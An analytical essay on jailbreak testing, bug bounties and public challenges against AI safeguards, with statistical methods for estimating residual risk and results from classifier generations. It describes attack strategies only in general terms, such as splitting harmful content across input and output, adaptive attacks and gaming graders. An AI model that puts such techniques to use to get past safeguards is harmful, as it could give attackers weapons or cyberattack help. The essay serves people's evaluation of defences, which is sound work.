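# Whether red-teaming and jailbreak bug bounties keep pace with a growing attack surface

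## What jailbreak testing is and what it is meant to show

Jailbreak testing means trying to break an AI model's protections to learn how well they hold. The models tested are the large language models behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with tools. Developers want to keep these models from helping anyone with biological or chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past the safeguards against such help. Some testers work for the developer, some work for governments or specialist firms, and others are independent and hope to win prize money. The developer fixes the failures they find and also cites the testing as evidence that the risk of misuse is low.

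### Why a capable model needs safeguards

Developers mostly release models that could help an attacker and put safeguards around them. A safeguard is any measure that stops a user from getting harmful help. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, explains why its members do not rely on removing dangerous knowledge from models instead. Training data about pathogens lets a model help with vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful for legitimate science. Even after removal, a model can sometimes infer the missing knowledge from harmless information, and a user can include it with their question.

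Developers stack several safeguards, on the theory that an attacker who beats one will run into the next. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model OpenAI released that April, describes the company's safeguards against cyberattacks. The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests that clearly enable things like password theft. The second layer consists of classifiers, separate automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. OpenAI runs a fast classifier to pick out anything to do with cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model that sorts the flagged answers by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. The next layer deals with accounts instead of messages. If an account crosses a risk threshold, an automated system and sometimes a person review its usage, and OpenAI can restrict, suspend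 or ban it. Finally, OpenAI reserves some capabilities for security professionals whose identity it has checked.

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and the developer has to choose which error it prefers. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its post about the model Claude Fable 5. An attacker who gets just past the boundary then lands in this "safety margin" and gets little of use. Legitimate users have some requests refused as a result, and the classifiers also need computing power. Anthropic's first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. For the second generation, in January 2026, Anthropic reported about 1%, mostly because a first check that uses little computing power now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious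 exchanges to a more demanding one.

The same redesign showed that layers that work individually can fail together. The older system used one classifier for the model's input and another for its output, and attackers found ways to make each text look harmless when checked separately. Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the input and output together, and successful attempts by its human testers fell by more than half. This is a good reason to test the whole stack as well as its parts, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

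Monitoring and bans work more slowly than classifiers and matter most after a jailbreak has succeeded. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that someone will likely find a jailbreak with very broad reach eventually. The company aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch the people using them, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for that purpose.

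All this applies only when the developer runs the model on its own machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can run it without an outside classifier or an account that the developer could ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the fundamental limits on safeguarding such models.

### Why universal jailbreaks worry developers most

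Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A task-specific jailbreak gets a model to comply with one harmful request or a narrow set of them, while a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. The boundary between the two is defined differently from test to test.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because serious misuse usually takes many steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be weapon maker needs good answers to thirty questions, and that each question needs its own jailbreak, which takes a day to develop. The attacker would have to work for a month and send thirty bursts of suspicious traffic, any of which might get the account banned. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would only have to develop one. Anthropic made the same point in a July 2026 draft scheme for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which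 said that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step when harm depends on completing several.

The argument is weaker for hacking than for weapons. A single unknown flaw in widely used software can be worth a great deal, and Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the severity of a narrow, unreliable jailbreak if it reveals such a flaw. So failing to find a universal jailbreak is probably more reassuring about biological weapons than about cyberattacks.

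A jailbreak's usefulness to an attacker depends on the quality of the model's answers as well as on the jailbreak's breadth. Many jailbreaks make the answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. When Anthropic measured it on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, some techniques cut the model's score from 74% to as low as 32%. Others reduced the score much less, which Anthropic found concerning, since attackers can presumably search for those techniques.

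A jailbreak's severity also depends on uplift, meaning how much further the model takes an attacker than the tools already available. Anthropic's grading scheme includes the example of a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell software flaw. In December 2021, when the example assumes nothing else could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would rate as merely informational, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted its own rating system, in which the gain over existing tools also limits the overall rating, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A count of jailbreaks that ignores uplift is therefore a rather poor measure of danger.

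### Four forms of test

A **red-teaming campaign** is a time-limited effort by testers whom the developer has chosen. For Fable 5, Anthropic listed the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), several private organisations and its own staff, who by Anthropic's count spent thousands of hours on testing in total. Such testers often test the system before release, and the developer may give them the harmful requests to try and the rubric for scoring the answers. They succeed if they get answers that count as violations under the rubric. Campaigns can also measure time to jailbreak, the working time testers need to develop a jailbreak that meets a stated threshold. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

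Testing campaigns generally end when the scheduled time runs out. After UK AISI's finding, OpenAI changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external campaigns. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known failures, but it does not show what a new group of testers would have found.

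A **bug bounty** pays outsiders for qualifying failures they report. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is typical of current programs. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement, then get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced public model with the live classifiers attached, and a confidential set of harmful biological questions. A new universal jailbreak earns up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Testers may not publish what they find without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Some bounties come earlier in a system's life. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that it had not yet deployed.

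OpenAI's terms were narrower. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its biology questions, from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation, and only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. It also announced that after 27 July only the newer GPT-5.6 would count, so a bounty with no end date can still stop for any particular model. Most developers offer nothing comparable. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, counts OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. (Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows these routes from the reporting side.)

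A **public challenge** is a bounty or contest that anyone may enter for a fixed period. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran for a week in February 2025. Entrants attacked a version of Claude guarded by classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all eight. Entrants had an advantage over real attackers because an automated grader told them whether an answer was good enough. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and updated them against jailbreaks that were working.

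In **automated testing**, one program sends attack prompts to the model and another scores the answers, until the list of prompts or the budget runs out. The result is the percentage of prompts that succeed. In a test of the same classifier system, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them.

Automated testing is useful because anyone with access can run the same attacks on rival models. FAR.AI did so for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which automatically combines more than 60 common jailbreak techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four frontier models and none against the two strongest. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from public red-teaming competitions and keeps the test items private so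 that developers cannot train on them.

The drawback of a fixed list is that it contains only attacks somebody has already thought of. A determined attacker uses an adaptive attack, which is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence. Automated tests can imitate this up to a point. For instance, OpenAI's current jailbreak evaluation uses attack strategies that probe and escalate over a conversation, though OpenAI also derived these from earlier red-teaming exercises.

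### Attack surface, coverage and residual risk

Suppose a security inspector tests 80 of a building's 100 outside doors in a year and has the bad locks replaced. Meanwhile, the owner adds a wing with 100 more doors. The next year she tests 120 doors, but the share she has tested falls from 80% to 60%. She has probably also tried each door in only a few ways, such as testing the lock and the handle but never the hinges.

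The attack surface is all the inputs, products, tools and kinds of interaction through which someone can attack a model's safeguards. OpenAI's bounty for Codex Desktop covered one part of an attack surface that also includes ChatGPT and the API for outside programmers. Coverage is the share of the attack surface, and of the possible attacks on it, that testing has tried. Nobody can calculate it as a percentage, because a developer can count its products but not the possible attacks on them. Residual risk is the risk from failures that remain after testing and repair.

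Release decisions depend on residual risk. In the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first checks whether a model is capable enough to enable severe harm. If it is, the developer adds safeguards, assesses how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some developers and outside researchers have begun to write this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both approaches require test results to support a conclusion about attacks that testers did not try.

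Whether red-teaming and jailbreak bug bounties can keep pace with a growing attack surface involves two questions. The first is what a finished test shows about the system tested, given how many testers there were, how long they had and what they were looking for. The second is whether testing grows as fast as the models' abilities, the range of products that use them, and the tools available to attackers, which include the models themselves.

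When hard testing turns up few jailbreaks, optimists conclude that those remaining are rare and difficult to find, and that repeated attack and repair keeps them so. Anthropic reports a discovery rate (qualifying failures per unit of testing effort) of one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on its newer classifiers, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of such work. Sceptics answer that a test shows only what those testers failed to do in the time they had, and that attackers' options grow faster than anyone can check them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that progress on worst-case robustness has been slow.

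## What can be inferred when testers find nothing

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team that finds no risks has not shown that the risks are low, and its results depend partly on how the exercise is set up. Statistics can help estimate how large the risk could still be after testers find nothing. Surgeons and aircraft engineers had to interpret clean records long before AI developers did. Their formulas are easy to apply to jailbreak testing, but the assumptions behind them carry over much less well.

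### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt on a system has the same probability p of producing a jailbreak, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt comes to nothing with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all come to nothing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean record became surprising? Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

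n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. That leaves np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n trials, 3/n is an upper bound on its probability, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can only rule out injury rates above about 3%. Drug companies make the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and regulators expect them to, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

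Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours red-teaming a model and find no universal jailbreak. If each hour counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is 3 in 1,000, or one jailbreak per 333 hours. Even at that rate, testers would find nothing in one of every twenty campaigns of this length. At the same rate, attackers who spent a total of 10,000 hours would find about thirty jailbreaks. To lower the bound to one jailbreak per 10,000 hours, the developer would need 30,000 hours of testing with no jailbreak found, roughly a year's work for fifteen people.

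The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and people who treat it as an estimate can also overstate the risk. A 100-hour test of a perfectly secure system would still give a bound of one jailbreak per 33 hours, because the test is short. Drug-safety staff face the same problem when the rule suggests that an unseen side effect is more common than it really is.

One success in n attempts raises the upper bound on the true rate only from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the attempts were independent, Anthropic's one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 42,000.

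### How long a clean record is likely to last

A developer about to release a model wants to know how likely the safeguards are to survive the next period of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, addressed the equivalent question for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that a requirement for some systems to fail less than once in a billion hours had directly prompted the work. The 1993 paper used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief in every possible failure rate (the prior) and revises it as evidence comes in.

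Say that jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of t₀ clean hours is then e^(−λt₀). Suppose also that the observer starts with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, belief in each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), and scaling it so that the total comes to 1 gives the density t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving t further hours is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the revised beliefs gives the answer:

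∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), with λ running from zero to infinity

So a clean record of any length has an even chance of doubling. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. These are hours of attack, so a hundred people who each spend ten hours a week looking for jailbreaks would get through 10,000 in ten weeks. The aircraft engineer would need a billion clean hours of testing, which is more than 100,000 years, to have even odds of another billion hours without a failure.

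The flat prior treats ten jailbreaks an hour as no less plausible than one a year, so anyone who thinks the developer did competent work will object to it. Littlewood and Strigini themselves called it "rather unrealistic". There is no neutral replacement either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to carry no information can lead to conflicting advice when the event has never happened, and recommends using a prior that includes whatever the observer knows.

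Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, from 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer starts out giving the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, and the test raises it to only 50%.

A developer might base that confidence on its track record. An observer who starts from ignorance and has seen n successes in n tries should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer's safeguards had held on five earlier models, the chance that they would hold on the sixth would be 6/7, or 86%. This is too low to support a claim of very low risk, and it assumes that the sixth model resembles the other five. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

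A developer that tests each layer of its safeguards separately and multiplies the miss rates will probably underestimate how many harmful requests get past all of them. If two classifiers each miss one harmful request in 100, together they would miss one in 10,000, but only if their misses are independent. Software engineers have had separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one version might still work if another failed. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to pass one classifier is presumably more likely to pass the next.

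Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better mathematics would not close the gap, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. One alternative was to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Anthropic's plan to catch people after a successful jailbreak follows much the same logic.

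### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume that hours of testing are independent draws, made at a constant rate by people who resemble the attackers, on a system that stays the same. Jailbreak testing doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions, and the resulting errors bias the estimates in different directions.

The first assumption to fail is independence, because testers repeat themselves and each other. If 1,000 hours of work amounted to thorough trials of only 50 distinct ideas, then n is 50, and the upper bound on the chance that the next idea works is 6%. At that rate, an attacker with twelve fresh ideas would have about an even chance of success. Overlap therefore makes the usual bound too low and falsely reassuring. Testers who divide the search among themselves cover more per hour than a random search would, so for them the bound is too high.

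A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for a program that nobody is attacking, because its users do not get better at crashing it with practice, whereas attackers do improve. If a jailbreak takes one person 40 hours of continuous work to develop, with each partial success leading to the next, a hundred testers who each spend ten hours will log 1,000 hours without a finding and learn nothing about that jailbreak. The bound is then too low for any attacker more patient than the testers. Experienced testers can produce the opposite effect, because they try their most promising ideas early and their later hours yield less. I can't say with confidence which effect is usually larger, but a campaign with many part-time testers is especially exposed to the first.

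Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and they knew of no way to apply a result from one environment to another. With jailbreaks, real use is whatever attackers choose to do. Testers often have an easier time than attackers, with free access, feedback on their answers and no risk of a ban, which makes the bound too high for an ordinary attacker. But the bound is also pushed too low by limits that attackers ignore, such as a set list of questions, a single product or a deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, away from the closed model's monitoring.

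Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark measures how thoroughly an attacker searches a set of harms that the developers fixed in advance. People and programs working within that set will not find a harm outside it, however long they search. In a current open-weight model, Gaikwad found harms that surfaced in non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed. He proposes recruiting evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that systems that behave safely in simple, controlled settings often fail in more complex ones, and that red-teaming is particularly difficult where several AI agents interact.

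The bound also applies only to the event that testers were counting. Finding no universal jailbreak does not limit how common task-specific ones could be. If the grader detects only half of the successful attempts, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Finally, the system changes, and strictly speaking, every change to the model or its safeguards sets t₀ back to zero. Most repairs presumably help, in which case the system is now more secure than the old hours suggest. Littlewood and Strigini warned against relying on this, because a repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without trouble. They reported that some large programs eventually reached a point where the next repair was as likely to do harm as good. When a developer adds a tool or a new product,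 the old bound is probably too low, since no one has tested the addition.

### Estimating what remains unseen

The formulas above use only the length of the clean record. Testers usually find at least minor failures, and the pattern of those finds contains information about the failures they have not found. Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate for a similar problem. If they have caught n butterflies, they estimate the probability that the next one belongs to a species they have not yet seen as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species they have caught exactly once.

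Any butterfly in the collection could have been the last to arrive. It would then have been a new species only if the collection held no other specimen of its kind, which is true of exactly f₁ of the n butterflies. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing. Test inputs take the place of butterflies, and a species can be anything the tester wants to track, such as a part of the program that an input reaches. Suppose a million random inputs have triggered no bug and have reached 50 parts of the program exactly once each. The chance that the next input reaches a new part is then about 50 in a million. A first bug would also count as something new, so *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats this figure as an upper bound on the chance of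 triggering one. In this example the rule of three gives a tighter bound, 3 in a million. But Good-Turing also shows whether testing is still reaching new parts of the program, and testers can extrapolate the figure to a longer campaign.

A jailbreak bounty could use the same arithmetic. If hunters had submitted 200 working jailbreaks, and 30 techniques had appeared only once, the chance that the next working jailbreak used an unseen technique would be about 15%. The organisers would have to keep duplicates to calculate f₁, the number of techniques submitted only once. They would also have to decide what counts as the same technique, and narrower categories would produce more singletons and a higher estimate. Good-Turing also assumes that the next jailbreak comes from the same population of hunters as the first 200, so unrepresentative testers would still bias the estimate.

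Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how much more effort it would take to find the remaining bugs by fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until something breaks. They used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they rescaled the times in their records as though more machines had done the same work faster and shared every discovery with no overhead. Under these generous assumptions, 512 machines could reproduce in under a minute the crashes that took one machine almost six hours. But each additional new bug took a multiple of the machines that the last one had needed.

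Their explanation is that a few bugs are easy to find and many are extremely rare. If each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before, each takes twice as much testing to find. The pattern does not hold if all bugs are equally likely or only one is left. Littlewood and Strigini had seen a milder version in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

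This gives defenders who search first an advantage. In Böhme and Falk's illustration, a company increases its fuzzing from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five. A similar claim about jailbreak testing is reasonable if jailbreaks are distributed like bugs, which is uncertain.

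The problem is that this assumes the attacker uses the same fuzzer. One practitioner who commented on the results pointed out that a better method can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. A new jailbreak technique would do the same to the effort needed to get past safeguards. Böhme and Falk also observe that in a program nobody has fuzzed before, most vulnerabilities are found with relatively little effort. The same may well be true of a newly launched AI product, even if its developer has spent a long time testing older ones.

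### Forecasting from near misses

One limitation of software testing applies only partly to language models. A program either fails on an input or does not, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers cannot assume it will behave similarly on similar inputs. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws a refusal in one test might draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester can measure that probability before the harmful answer appears.

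In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, present a method for forecasting behaviors that tests may be too small to reveal. Tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is about 63%. A test of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly find nothing.

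The method first estimates each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. It then converts p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

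log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query among 100,000, they extend the line to the point where S(ψ) is 1 in 100,000 and convert the score back into a probability.

They tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model generated 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst query in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. To save computing, in most experiments they measured the probability of one particular answer, or of a keyword in it, as a stand-in for real help.

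Misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time. The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for a simpler statistical fit. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler fit. It improves on counting failures, because 900 queries without a failure can only bound the failure rate at one in 300. But it is still a rather shaky basis for a release decision, since the forecast depends on ten data points and some of the misses are enormous.

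Several follow-ups appeared in 2026. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* took 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, used 30% of the total as a test set and predicted the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%. The predictions were reliable, though the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* covers how to score such estimates when the probabilities range from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. A good score has to penalise both estimates that are too low, which can hide a real failure, and estimates that are too high, which waste auditors' time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead fine-tunes the model so that its worst behaviour on a large set of tasks can be forecast more accurately from a small one.

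Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they limit their misuse experiments to adversaries who do not adapt. Within those limits, extending the line makes sense, because the worst of 90,000 queries is just a more extreme draw from the same distribution as the worst of 900. An attacker who adapts uses each refusal to revise the next prompt and keeps whatever seems to be working. The later prompts then come from a different distribution, one that the attacker is steering towards success, and the slope of the old line cannot be used to predict their results. Data from a trial release can correct for some differences between test and deployment, as Jones and colleagues note, but not for changes that come later. A developer can refit the line only after a new kind of prompt appears in its traffic, when someone is already using it.

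## Jailbreak bounties and public challenges

Forecasts based on a fixed set of queries fail when attackers adapt. Bounties address this by paying people to adapt their attacks. Anthropic has published the hours spent, query counts and successes for several of its bounties. These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic also built the safeguards, wrote the questions and graded the answers.

### Anthropic's first bounty

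Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks in summer 2024 and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other firms. Anthropic picked 405 of 800 applicants for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It estimates that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

The testers tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the classifiers, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. An automated grader compared each answer with one that a model without safeguards gave to the same question, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high. After submitting a report, a tester learned which answers had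 passed and could try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful tester passed on only six, even with all their reports combined.

Anthropic's headline figure of over 3,000 hours of testing is the low end of its estimate. Its best estimate, from usage logs, is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic calibrated this estimate on testers' self-reported hours, which it warns may have inflated the total. If testers found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the discovery rate of about one per 1,570 hours. A thousand amateurs each spending two hours a week would reach 1,570 hours in less than a week.

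A bigger problem is that the prototype that passed this test refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unsellable. Anthropic deliberately prioritized robustness and lists the refusal rate among the study's limitations. The clean record is therefore evidence that classifiers can hold off a few hundred people for two months if the developer accepts almost any level of disruption to legitimate users. It is much weaker evidence about the robustness of classifiers that customers would tolerate.

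The count of zero leaves out one report that seemed to get answers to every question. Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had deployed the classifiers, which meant users kept receiving up to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker would not care which component had failed, so for residual risk the count for the whole system is closer to one than to zero.

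The grader scored some of the partial successes too highly. In the most severe reports, testers mostly exploited the scoring, and Anthropic believes that many high-scoring answers would have been far less helpful than the unguarded model's. This lowers the estimate of how much harmful information got out. Testers also spent some of the 4,720 hours on beating the grader, and those hours are poor evidence of how well the classifiers resist someone who wants usable harmful information.

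The ten questions also varied widely in difficulty, with the easiest answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four. Because a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, the hardest few largely determined whether anyone succeeded. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which is sensible, but outsiders cannot check the choice when the questions are confidential.

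Anthropic used the best tester's result to illustrate how much partial success might help an attacker. If a weapons project has ten steps that each need a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The company says this assumes independent, equally difficult steps. The calculation also leaves out attackers who fail at one step and return the next day with a different jailbreak, and the bounty did not measure how often that works.

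### The public challenge of February 2025

The public challenge, held from 3 to 10 February 2025, tested a more practical system, whose classifiers Anthropic had retrained so that they added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on a sample of real traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later cited that figure and the challenge's one universal jailbreak for that generation of safeguards.

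The rules changed along with the system. Anyone could enter, whereas the first bounty had admitted only people Anthropic had vetted. Entrants faced eight questions instead of ten, all about chemical weapons, and had to pass them in order, as levels. They could submit attempts for grading as often as they liked and got the results immediately. There was no prize at first, but on the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

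Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the entrant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some others. The other two got detailed answers to every question but did not meet the contest's definition of universal, because they used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

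If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it would have reported that nobody got through. On 9 February, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, announced that someone had cleared every level but that a universal jailbreak had "yet to be found" (The Decoder, 2025). The result changed within about a day.

Leike put the effort up to that point at roughly 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages. Anthropic's final report also gives 3,700 hours, with "more than 300,000" chats from 339 participants. The final total either omits the last day's work or is rounded too coarsely to show it, so the true number of hours is probably somewhat higher. The participant count may also be low. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first level, which suggests that the company did not count those who tried it and failed.

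The first test produced no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, and the second, a public challenge, produced one in 3,700 hours. With numbers this small, both results are compatible with the same discovery rate per hour. If the rates were equal, a single success would come in the public challenge 44% of the time (3,700/8,420). The hours alone therefore give almost no reason to think that the second system was weaker, or that an open crowd outperforms a selected one.

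The participants, questions, feedback and classifiers all changed between the two tests, so even a large gap in results would have been hard to explain. The grader also added a little noise. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the submissions of the two entrants who had stopped at the last level.

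### Four generations of classifiers

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for four classifier systems that bounty hunters had attacked under broadly the same protocol. The later systems, which the company calls Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluate a model's output together with the input that produced it. The main measure was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

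| System | Model it protected | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 27 hours on average, for the four universal jailbreaks |
| Single classifier reading both together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 100 hours, for the one universal jailbreak |
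| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 33 hours on average, for the high-risk vulnerabilities |
| Production-grade version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 30 hours, for the only one |

The rate falls with each row, and Anthropic concludes that the last system is the most robust of the four. That may well be true, but the last row's rate is based on a single discovery.

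An exact test shows how much luck could explain. Suppose that the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break. Testers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two combined, and they sent 198,000 of their 893,000 queries, about 22%, to the newest. Each vulnerability would then have had a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system. The probability that no more than one of the 14 did so is

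(695/893)¹⁴ + 14 × (198/893) × (695/893)¹³ ≈ 0.030 + 0.119 ≈ 0.15

Even if nothing had improved, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%. The best single estimate is still that the new system is 3.7 times as hard to break per query, but the data are also consistent with no improvement. The result is inconclusive mostly because Anthropic's strongest system got the least testing. If testers had sent it 695,000 queries too, the same discovery rate would have produced three or four vulnerabilities, and the 15% probability would have fallen below 3%.

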